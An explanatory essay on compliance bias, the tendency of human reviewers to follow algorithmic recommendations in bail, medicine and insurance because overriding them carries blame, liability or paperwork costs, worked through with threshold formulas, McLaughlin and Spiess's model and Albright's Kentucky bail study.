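# How compliance bias erodes the error-correcting value of human oversight of algorithms

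## What is a human reviewer meant to correct, and why can overriding be costly?

Compliance bias is the tendency to follow an algorithm's recommendation more often than one's own belief in its correctness warrants, because overriding it has an extra personal downside. It can arise in any institution where an algorithm recommends and a person decides, as is now common in courts, hospitals, insurance and child welfare. Lawmakers often require this arrangement. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Green (2022) writes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that policymakers hope the human will correct mistaken or biased predictions and use discretion to treat a case on its own facts.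 The reviewer can do neither without sometimes overriding the algorithm, which means doing something other than what it recommends.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed physicians about imagined AI tools for psychiatry. One family doctor raised a case in which a tool flags a patient as a suicide risk, the doctor talks to the patient and senses that they are not acutely suicidal, and the patient then dies by suicide. The family doctor wondered whether the tool's warning would create liability. If a colleague made the same misjudgment about a patient the tool never flagged, and that patient also died, there would be no warning in the record for a lawyer to point to. A doctor who anticipates this has a reason unrelated to the patient to act on a doubtful flag.

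### The four outcomes of review

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or overrides it.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right | The right decision stands | Harmful override: a wrong decision replaces a right one |
| Algorithm is wrong | The error stands | Corrective override: a right decision replaces a wrong one |

The table covers decisions with two options, such as releasing or detaining a defendant. When there are more than two, such as a range of drug doses, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another.

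Review reduces errors only if corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones, and this is a harder test than it looks when the algorithm is usually right. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides just 5% of the 900 right ones spoils 45 decisions, and so has to correct more than 45 of the 100 errors before the review does any good. In general, if the algorithm is wrong with probability *e*, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *h* of its right ones, review changes the share of right decisions by

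*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *h*.

This is positive only when *c*/*h* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This count treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does far more harm than ordering a needless blood test, the count should weight each override by the harm it prevents or causes. A reviewer can then improve outcomes even if overriding increases the total number of errors.

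Overriding 5% of recommendations at random would correct 5 errors and create 45. The reviewer therefore needs a way to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The reviewer may have better judgment about the same facts, as when a radiologist reads an unusual scan better than the software does, or private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. In a case reported by Scientific American, a hospital's AI system generated a sepsis alert for a patient, and protocol called for a rapid infusion of fluids. A nurse named Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, realised that her kidneys could not cope with the extra volume, and refused to give the fluids even after the charge nurse told him to. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

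The reviewer and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. In the bail example in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), the judge learns from how the defendant answers questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a database of past defendants too large for any judge to remember. The ideal reviewer follows the algorithm except where their own information is better. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) measures this selectivity with a parameter, κ. A value above 1 means that people follow advice more often in the cases where they would have erred alone, a sign that they are using private information to choose when to follow. When overriding is costly, reviewers are pushed to follow the algorithm in precisely the cases where they have information it lacks.

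### What counts as compliance bias

McLaughlin and Spiess formalize this idea. If a judge releases a defendant who goes on to offend, the public bears some loss *c*, whatever the algorithm recommended. The judge's own loss is *c* if the algorithm recommended release and *c* + Δ if it recommended detention. Δ is an override cost, a burden that falls on the reviewer only for overriding. It carries no information about the defendant, but it raises the judge's override threshold, the probability of algorithmic error above which the reviewer overrides.

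The phenomenon has no settled name. McLaughlin and Spiess use the term "recommendation-dependent preferences" because the recommendation changes what the judge wants as well as what the judge believes, and they call the resulting behaviour over-adherence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) use "over-compliance" for excessive following that stems from automation bias, which has a different cause. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses "compliance bias" for something else, the tendency of AI agents to continue a task when they should stop.

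Automation bias means giving automated output too much weight, or checking it too little, so that people do not notice its errors or do not believe they are errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide its effects into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking in the evidence against it. Asking a reviewer in private, with nothing at stake, whether the recommendation was right would separate automation bias from compliance bias. A reviewer with automation bias would answer yes, while one with compliance bias would answer "probably not" despite having followed it. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into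 account. She did not have automation bias, but hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override.

The two biases look identical in the files because each leaves a record of someone following a wrong recommendation. They can also reinforce each other, because a reviewer who does not expect to act on doubts has little reason to look for errors. But they call for different remedies, since training people to spot errors does little for a nurse who has already spotted one and follows the recommendation anyway.

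Reviewers often follow an algorithm without being biased. A doctor may disagree with a tool at first, recall that it has usually been right in such disagreements, and conclude that it is probably right again. This is justified deference, based on the doctor's considered belief. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that superior average accuracy cannot by itself create a legal duty to follow a tool. On this view, the tool must also have regulatory approval, be endorsed by a recognised body and suit the patient at hand, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. Suitability matters outside the law too, because accuracy across a population is weak evidence that a tool will be accurate for a patient unlike those in its training data.

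In research on alarms, including *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, "compliance" is a neutral term for acting when the alarm sounds, and "reliance" means not acting when it is silent. The opposite of following an algorithm too much is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice more readily than its accuracy warrants.

### The kinds of override cost

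A reviewer may hesitate to override an algorithm for fear of regretting it. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, define regret as the negative emotion people feel on learning that an option they rejected would have turned out better. A judge inclined to release a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation, for example, may imagine learning that the defendant has committed a new offence and wishing they had followed the recommendation. This anticipated regret can sway the decision even if nobody else ever learns what the algorithm recommended.

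Other people may blame a reviewer whose override turns out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a hiring manager who has to account for a disappointing employee. This is easier if every indicator was favourable than if an algorithm had advised against the hire.

A doctor can face legal liability for following an algorithm as well as for overriding it. A psychiatrist told Stroud and colleagues that if a doctor trusts the machine and the patient dies, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. The legal cost of overriding is the difference between these two risks. According to Berz, English law favours following a tool once it has official endorsement. Following it then ordinarily supports a finding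 that the doctor acted reasonably. Departing from it is not negligent in itself, but it calls for a clinically reasoned explanation.

The difference need not always point that way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, work with four models of how people might judge a doctor whose patient has come to harm:

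- If they favour doctors who follow the AI, whatever it recommends, every override adds legal risk.
- If they care only whether the doctor gave standard care, overriding an unorthodox recommendation makes the doctor safer.
- If they care about both, overriding is risky when the AI recommends standard care, and the risks conflict when it recommends something else.
- If they leave the choice to the doctor's discretion, the legal override cost disappears.

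Employers can discipline staff who override an algorithm. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken* (2023), a lawsuit over the US insurer UnitedHealth's use of the nH Predict algorithm, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants set targets to keep patients' stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. They also allege that employees who deviated faced discipline and dismissal, whether or not a patient needed more care. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, a summary of reporting by the news outlet STAT, gives a similar account of pressure on staff. UnitedHealth calls the claims unfounded and says that medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

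Overriding can also take more approval, paperwork or effort than accepting. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at the child-welfare hotline see a risk score for most reports of possible neglect or abuse. When the score for the risk of a child's removal from home reaches 18 out of 20, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation, but not to open one. A form that demands written reasons only from those who override also makes overriding harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* endorses a more even-handed rule, under which clinicians record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one. If both notes take the same effort, the paperwork no longer makes overriding harder than accepting. The decision itself can still take more work. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023), in *Decision avoidance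 and post-decision regret*, observe that a default option takes less work to accept than to get around. A reviewer who can accept a projected discharge date with one click, for instance, has to work out a different date before entering it.

Regret, blame and liability mostly follow overrides that turn out badly, so a reviewer who is nearly certain of being right has little to fear from them. Approvals, forms and extra work come with every override, including those that correct an error. The discipline alleged in the UnitedHealth case would be similar, since reviewers would face it for deviating from the algorithm whether or not a patient was harmed.

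The penalties for overriding an algorithm also tend to be lopsided. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never answers for the mistake, because no one sees how that person would have behaved if free. McLaughlin and Spiess account for this by giving each direction of override its own penalty. In practice, the heavier penalty usually falls on those who depart from cautious advice.

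### Why following feels like going along

The reviewer is formally responsible for both following and overriding the algorithm, but the two decisions feel different. Norm theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, offers a plausible explanation. It holds that people treat doing nothing as normal and compare actions with it. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* explains that an omission therefore seems neutral whatever the outcome, while an action seems bad if doing nothing would have turned out better. Changing course also takes more intent and a deliberate plan, according to *At Least I Tried*, and that makes the choice feel more like one's own.

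A recommendation can become the normal course of action. In Hart's case, protocol had made giving fluids the expected step, so leaving the bag unused became a personal act that he had to defend to a senior colleague, even though he had physically done nothing. The important factor seems to be whether a choice departs from what others expect, regardless of whether it involves physical action.

When a recommendation sets the expected choice, a person who departs from it is more prone to "if only" thoughts. Kornowicz and colleagues make this point about departures from norms in general. A person who follows the recommendation can blame something else, such as the norm itself or whoever gave the advice, a form of relief that Han and colleagues describe. McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar conclusion through prospect theory, a model of choice in which people judge results against a reference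 point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the reference point is the result that following the recommendation would have brought, a failed override hurts more than an equally large success pleases.

Much of this psychology comes from research on choices unrelated to algorithms, such as whether to change an insurance policy, so applying it to reviewers is an inference. It suggests that reviewers feel pressure to follow the norm, whether or not the norm is to follow the algorithm. If everyone on a ward dismisses a certain alert, a nurse who acts on it will have to explain why.

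## How does the cost of overriding change which errors get corrected?

A reviewer who suspects that a recommendation is wrong has to decide how sure to be before acting on the suspicion. Suppose a wrong decision costs the reviewer 1 unit, and a wrong override costs *k* units on top of that, in blame or legal exposure. Let *p* be the reviewer's own estimate of the probability that the algorithm is wrong. Following costs *p* on average, since it goes wrong whenever the algorithm does. Overriding costs (1 − *p*)(1 + *k*), since it goes wrong whenever the algorithm was right. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

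*p* > (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. At *k* = 0 it is 50%, so the reviewer chooses whichever option is more likely to be right. The threshold rises to 80% at *k* = 3 and 95% at *k* = 18. A reviewer who faces *k* = 3 and thinks the algorithm has a 70% chance of being wrong will still follow its recommendation, because 70% is below the threshold.

Every override requires paperwork and approvals, whatever its outcome. If these add a fixed cost *f*, overriding costs (1 − *p*) + *f*, and the threshold becomes (1 + *f*)/2. A cost of *f* = 0.6 gives the same 80% threshold as *k* = 3. A reviewer who is certain will still override however large *k* is, but at *f* = 1 nobody overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the fixed cost as an extension of their model and find this prediction less realistic for most of the motives they discuss, though it does fit an employer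 who penalises every departure from the algorithm.

Errors also differ in severity. If a mistake means a loss of *s* for the reviewer and a wrong override adds a fixed penalty *k*, the reviewer must be at least (*s* + *k*)/(2*s* + *k*) certain to override. With *k* = 3, that threshold is 80% for a minor error (*s* = 1) but only 57% for a grave one (*s* = 10), so a fixed penalty mostly discourages reviewers from correcting minor errors. If the penalty grows in proportion to the loss, the threshold is the same for both. Loss aversion acts like a proportional penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if losses, measured against the result of following the recommendation, weigh λ times as much as gains, the effect is the same as an extra penalty of λ − 1 times the original loss. The threshold is 67% for λ = 2 and reaches 95% only at λ = 19, so a threshold that high probably requires institutional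 penalties as well.

Doctors can also face liability for following a wrong recommendation, which lowers the threshold. If this liability adds a penalty of *g*, the threshold becomes (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k* + *g*). When *k* and *g* are equal, the threshold returns to 50%, however large the two penalties are.

The theory of medical decision-making has a similar formula, though doctors have not widely used it in practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. If we replace the disease with "the algorithm is wrong" and treatment with overriding, and set *B* to 1 and *H* to 1 + *k*, the formula gives the override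 threshold. In a variant from *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, *B* and *H* stand for the regret of failing to act and the regret of acting harmfully. A doctor who would regret a failed override four times as much as an uncorrected error needs to be more than 80% sure that the algorithm is wrong before overriding it.

### Why an accurate algorithm warrants few overrides

The estimate *p* combines the algorithm's general record with what the reviewer notices about the case. Before looking at the case, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are *e* to (1 − *e*), where *e* is again the algorithm's error rate. Evidence favours error by *L* to 1 if it is *L* times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right, and Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by *L*. The threshold corresponds to odds of (1 + *k*) to 1, so the reviewer overrides when

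*L* > (1 + *k*)(1 − *e*)/*e*.

When overriding carries no penalty and the algorithm errs 10% of the time, an override is justified only if the evidence is more than 9 times as likely when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right. At an error rate of 1%, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. A penalty of *k* = 3 raises these thresholds to 36 and 396. Suppose a nurse sees something that is 20 times as likely when an alert is wrong as when it is right. If the alert system errs 10% of the time, there is a 69% chance that this alert is wrong, and a nurse who faces no penalty should override it. If the system errs 1% of the time, the chance is only 17%, and the nurse should follow the alert.

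Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the same dependence in signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise when the two look alike. The best cut-off depends on how common the signal is and on what each kind of mistake costs. Their formula can also show how often a good reviewer would override. Suppose that a reviewer's suspicion is a score that follows a bell curve, and that the scores average two standard deviations higher when the recommendation is wrong. This is fairly good evidence, though the two curves still overlap. A reviewer who uses it as well as possible gets these results:

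| Algorithm's error rate | Override rate, *k* = 0 | Errors corrected, *k* = 0 | Override rate, *k* = 3 | Errors corrected, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 67% | 11% | 40% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 46% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 10% | 0.03% | 2% |

In the bottom row, a reviewer with no override cost overrides about one recommendation in 700 and leaves 90% of the errors uncorrected. This reviewer is not biased and could do better only with better evidence, because further overrides based on the same evidence would spoil more right recommendations than they corrected wrong ones.

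The penalty for overriding makes reviewers defer beyond this justified level. For the algorithm that errs 10% of the time, it cuts the share of errors corrected from 46% to 21%. The override rate falls to 2.4%, close to the 2.2% that an unpenalised reviewer would have with an algorithm that errs 5% of the time.

### McLaughlin and Spiess's model

The derivation so far treats a recommendation simply as right or wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess build a fuller model, in which a designer chooses the algorithm and a reviewer then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In the bail example, detention is safe and release is risky. The outcome is bad if the defendant would offend or fail to appear when released, and good otherwise. Detaining a harmless defendant costs the public *c*₁, and releasing a dangerous one costs *c*₂:

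| Public's loss | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe decision | *c*₁ | 0 |
| Risky decision | 0 | *c*₂ |

The reviewer bears the same losses, plus a penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation:

| Reviewer's loss | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" recommended, safe decision | *c*₁ | 0 |
| "Safe" recommended, risky decision | 0 | *c*₂ + Δ₂ |
| "Risky" recommended, safe decision | *c*₁ + Δ₁ | 0 |
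| "Risky" recommended, risky decision | 0 | *c*₂ |

With no penalties, the reviewer takes the risky action when the probability of a bad outcome is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If *c*₁ is 1 for wrongful detention and *c*₂ is 4 for wrongful release, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less. A recommendation to detain lowers this limit to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂), which is 10% if Δ₂ is 5. The information in the recommendation may also justifiably raise the judge's estimate of the risk. But if the judge still estimates the risk at 15% after considering that information, the judge detains the defendant only because of the penalty. A recommendation to release raises the limit to (*c*₁ + Δ₁)/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁). When *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1, these limits are equivalent to the override threshold above, with Δ in place of *k*.

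According to Proposition 1 in the paper, larger penalties never make reviewers follow recommendations less often, and usually make them follow recommendations more often. As the penalties grow without limit, the probability of a mistaken override falls to zero, because reviewers override only when they are sure.

Under Proposition 2, the public's expected loss never falls as the penalties rise. The penalties change no facts about the defendant, so they can only move the reviewer away from the decision that the evidence supports. The harm depends on how uncertain the case is. A reviewer who knows what will happen has no mistakes to fear and ignores the penalty. When either choice might well be wrong, agreement with the algorithm can become the reviewer's main consideration.

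By the same proposition, a recommendation can be worse than none. The proof uses a very large penalty and an algorithm that knows much less than the reviewer, but a moderate penalty can be enough. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time and a tool is right 70% of the time, with independent errors and two equally likely diagnoses. When they disagree, the tool is wrong 79% of the time. With no penalty, the doctor overrides the tool at every disagreement and stays at 90% accuracy. At *k* = 3, the threshold for overriding is 80%, slightly above 79%, so the doctor always follows the tool and accuracy drops to 70%. The error rate triples from 10% to 30%, even though the doctor knows exactly how accurate the tool is. At *k* = 2, the threshold would be 75%, so the doctor would still override at every disagreement and stay at 90%.

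In the model, if overriding carries no penalty, a reviewer who correctly interprets the algorithm's recommendation does no worse with it than alone, because the reviewer can always disregard it. A penalty can make the reviewer do worse than alone. But if the algorithm recommends the best decision it can make from its own data, the overrides the reviewer still makes can only improve on it, so review with a penalty is on average no worse than the algorithm alone.

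### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, a judge sees one score, *H*, and the algorithm uses another, *M*. The two scores are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant is dangerous exactly when *H* + *M* is at least 1. Wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing a defendant each carry a loss of 1. The algorithm recommends detention when *M* is above ½ and release otherwise. If the judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the defendant offends, the judge loses an extra *D*. Overriding a recommendation to release carries no penalty.

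When the algorithm recommends detention, *M* lies somewhere between ½ and 1, and 25% of these recommendations are wrong. The judge cannot see *M* but can work out the risk from *H*. For any *H* up to ½, the defendant is dangerous if *M* is at least 1 − *H*, which covers a stretch of length *H* out of the ½ that remains possible. The risk is therefore 2*H*. The judge releases the defendant when this is at most 1/(2 + *D*), which means when *H* is at most 0.5/(2 + *D*). Out of 1,600 recommendations to detain, 400 of them wrong, the results are:

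| Extra loss *D* | Released if *H* is at most | Overrides | Corrective | Harmful | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 400 (25%) | 300 | 100 | 200 (12.5%) |
| 2 | 0.125 | 200 (12.5%) | 175 | 25 | 250 (15.6%) |
| 8 | 0.05 | 80 (5%) | 76 | 4 | 328 (20.5%) |

As *D* rises from 0 to 2 to 8, the share of overrides that are right increases from 75% to 87.5% to 95%, but the share of the algorithm's errors that the judge corrects falls from 75% to 44% to 19%. A court that audited only its judges' overrides would rate the judge with *D* = 8 highest, even though that judge corrects the fewest errors.

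The penalty also changes which errors the judge corrects. At *D* = 8, the judge still releases defendants who seem at least 90% likely to be harmless. The penalty deters 320 overrides in cases where the judge puts that chance between 50% and 90%. This prevents 96 wrongful releases but keeps 224 harmless people in jail.

Even so, the judge in this example errs less often with the algorithm than without it. The judge and the algorithm would each err in 25% of cases alone. Together, across both kinds of recommendation, they err in 12.5% of cases at *D* = 0 and 16.5% at *D* = 8. The rate cannot exceed 18.75%, because the recommendations to release carry no penalty and remain useful.

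In the paper's second example, the probability that the defendant is dangerous is the average of *H* and *M*, and the judge sees the algorithm's risk score itself. With no penalty, the judge again overrides 25% of the implied recommendations to detain. But even the most harmless-looking defendant in this group has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so the judge can never be more than 75% sure that detention is wrong. At *D* = 2, the threshold for overriding is exactly 75%, so the penalty eliminates overrides, whereas it only halved them in the first example.

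### Changing the recommendations

The direct remedy is to lower the penalty for overriding. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) proposes hospital protocols that shield clinicians from liability when they override a flawed recommendation. In this model, however, clinicians face the penalty when they override a recommendation that turns out to have been sound. A shield that covered only flawed recommendations would not reduce their fear of that penalty, so to lower the threshold for overriding, it would have to cover reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

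McLaughlin and Spiess consider what a designer can do when the penalty can't be removed. The first option is to issue the distorting recommendation less often. In the uniform example with *D* = 8, the best point for switching from "release" to "detain" moves from *M* = 0.5 to about 0.62. The algorithm then recommends release for some defendants whom it would detain if it were deciding alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the best switching point moves in this direction for small penalties under certain regularity conditions, and note that it can move the other way in unusual cases.

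The second option is to withhold uncertain recommendations. A hospital tool might return "I don't know" when a patient's data are ambiguous, as a sepsis algorithm by Shashikumar and colleagues does. If nobody can accuse the reviewer of having defied a recommendation, the penalty disappears in those cases. Working out the best cut-offs for the uniform example gives these error rates over all cases:

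| Design | *D* = 0 | *D* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two recommendations, switching at ½ | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Two recommendations, best switching point | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Two recommendations and a neutral option, best cut-offs | 8.3% | 9.6% |

Moving the switching point undoes only about a quarter of the damage. The neutral option undoes far more, partly because three possible messages give the judge more information about *M* than two do. This benefit doesn't depend on override costs, so the error rate falls even at *D* = 0. The drop is larger at *D* = 8, from 15.5% to 9.6%, because the algorithm now recommends detention only when *M* is above about 0.77.

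Withholding a numerical risk score is harder to justify, because it takes information away from the judge. If there were no penalty for overriding, it could only make decisions worse. When there is a penalty, hiding the scores closest to the dividing line can improve decisions, because those scores carry little information about the right decision, but the recommendation they imply sharply changes the judge's incentives. In the second bail example at *D* = 2, the judge releases a defendant just below the line if *H* is under about ½, but never releases one just above it.

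Withholding recommendations works only if people aren't blamed for deciding without one. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that this may be unrealistic if a missing score itself signals high or low risk. Withholding also changes how people see the remaining recommendations. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people choosing between personal-finance options learned that their AI adviser gave only "high-value" recommendations and otherwise displayed "No advice available". In a hospital, labelling recommendations "high-value" could make them harder to defy. Noti and Chen found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get, though it could also improve their accuracy.

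*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses a different method to give advice selectively. If the system gives no advice, the person's first judgment stands. If its advice would contradict that judgment, the system uses the person's confidence to estimate how likely they are to accept it, then weighs the expected gain against the cost of advising them. A cost of overriding complicates this calculation because people may accept advice they do not believe.

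### The experiment on recommendation design

The later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, includes an online experiment in which 1,083 subjects each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. The subject knew which role the applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All of the engineering applicants were good, 60% of the sales applicants were, and 40% of the communications applicants were. A perfectly rational person with either piece of information alone would have been right 76% of the time.

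A control group had no algorithm. A "predictive" algorithm recommended whatever was best for each personality type overall. A "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that subjects would hire them anyway, and gave the best advice for the other two roles. Two other versions, "triage" and "complementary triage", withheld recommendations for types B and C.

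| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Subjects with the predictive algorithm did about as well as if they had followed it every time, so their overrides did roughly as much harm as good. With the other three algorithms, overrides improved the results. The complementary algorithm gave some bad advice about engineers, and subjects often knew to ignore it. An algorithm that would make worse decisions on its own can therefore help people make better ones, provided they feel free to override it in the right places.

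This is weaker support for withholding than it may seem. The complementary algorithm never withheld anything and had the highest score, though its lead over complementary triage was too small to be statistically reliable. A perfectly rational subject would have done best with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. The researchers suspect that real subjects did worse with it because it was complex. The experiment also didn't penalize overriding. Subjects could win a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct, whether or not they had followed the algorithm. The results show the value of designing advice around what people already know, but they don't show how well the same designs would work on someone who fears blame.

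The paper's theory suggests how fear would change the best design. In the theory, whether a recommendation is worth making depends on κ, which measures how selectively people follow advice. If both kinds of hiring mistake are equally bad, the algorithm should advise against hiring a type of applicant only if at least 1/(1 + κ) of those whom people hire unaided turn out to be bad. In the control group, 43% of the type A applicants whom subjects hired were bad, so advising against type A is worthwhile only if κ is at least about 1.3. An override cost large enough to make people follow every recommendation would lower κ to 1, because they would follow advice equally often whether or not they would have erred alone. The designer should then give no advice about type A and make recommendations only where the algorithm outperforms the unaided person.

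### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that reviewers interpret the evidence correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge knows how often each recommendation is wrong and how to combine it with what the defendant says in court. Real reviewers may know little about either. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged images with qualitative advice from an opaque AI. The paper concludes that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength. In the hiring experiment, 376 of the 961 subjects who had an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong, even though they could see exactly how it worked. The better designs had a larger advantage among those who answered every question correctly.

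An override cost does not always do harm if reviewers misjudge the evidence. An overconfident reviewer who is right only 40% of the time when feeling 70% sure would do better with a higher threshold for overriding. Advice can also change how sure people feel. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In one of its studies, 853 participants had no control over whether they received advice. When they had AI advice, money at stake made them more willing to suspend judgment and more often correct. Rewards and penalties may therefore affect how people weigh advice as well as the threshold they apply afterwards.

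The model also assumes that reviewers adjust their threshold fully to the penalty. But Lynn and colleagues note that people in signal detection experiments do not easily adapt their cut-offs to the payoffs, and Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that doctors' actual treatment thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. The figures of 80% and 95% are therefore better read as showing the direction and rough size of the effect. Albright's study of bail decisions examines whether recommendations change how real judges weigh the two kinds of error.

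Apart from avoiding the penalty, the reviewer in the model has the same goals as the public. But McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if a judge cares too little about wrongful detention, for example, pressure to follow a well-designed algorithm could improve decisions, even if some private information is lost.

Finally, the model assumes that the judge sees *H* without effort. In practice, someone has to question the defendant or read the file, and a penalty for failed overrides reduces the benefit of doing so. In the uniform example, a judge who follows every recommendation to detain makes 25 errors per 100. With no penalty, looking at *H* saves the judge the equivalent of 12.5 errors. It saves 6.25 at *D* = 2 and only 2.5 at *D* = 8, because the judge rarely acts on *H* and is penalized heavily when an override fails. If the effort of looking at 100 files outweighs the benefit of avoiding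 2.5 errors, the judge at *D* = 8 will stop looking, and the error rate among recommendations to detain will rise from 20.5% back to 25%, the same as with no judge.

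## Do people follow algorithms because overriding them is costly?

Court files can show that a judge followed a recommendation, but they rarely show why. The recommendation may have changed the judge's beliefs about the defendant or the consequences the judge would face for a mistake. To separate these effects, researchers need cases where officials received a recommendation but no new information. Such cases are rare because institutions usually introduce an algorithm's predictions and recommendations together. Hausman (2024) found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities' algorithm stopped recommending release, but the algorithm's risk predictions changed at the same time. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in Kentucky's bail courts where the two effects are easier to separate.

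### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and described the case to a judge by phone, all within 24 hours of booking. The judge set bail in a few minutes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist's twelve questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

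On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. The legislature was asking for a big change, since about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match their existing practice, the law would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4, but it did so for scores below 14.

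This law should have had no effect if recommendations only inform judges, since judges could already learn that a defendant was "low" or "moderate" risk. But if recommendations also reduce the harm a mistake does to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common. Albright models judges as worrying about their reputations, which only visible mistakes can damage, so a wrongful release can hurt a judge but a wrongful detention can't. A judge who released someone on the legislature's recommendation could blame the legislature if the release turned out to be a mistake.

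This differs a little from the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which falls on a judge who defies a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. A Kentucky judge who defied the recommendation by setting money bail had little to fear, because wrongly setting bail is a mistake that stays hidden. The law instead reduced the judge's risk from following the recommendation. The effect on the decision is similar, because a judge weighs the risk of following against the risk of defying. The judge in the earlier bail example released anyone whose risk was 20% or less. If a recommendation halved the judge's loss from a wrongful release, that limit would rise to 33%.

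Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The first design compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, where there was no new recommendation. Relative to the high-risk cases, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The rise appears at every score from 0 to 13. If the courts had become more lenient in general, the rate should also have risen for high-risk defendants, but it did not.

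The second design uses cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. They also got a milder label and were less likely to have a felony conviction, so a simple comparison would mix three effects. Because the differences in labels and convictions existed before the law, Albright measured how much more often judges granted lenient bail just below the line than just above it, both before and after the law, and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. The table also shows the gap at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

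| Gap in lenient bail at the line | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (label and recommendation differ) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
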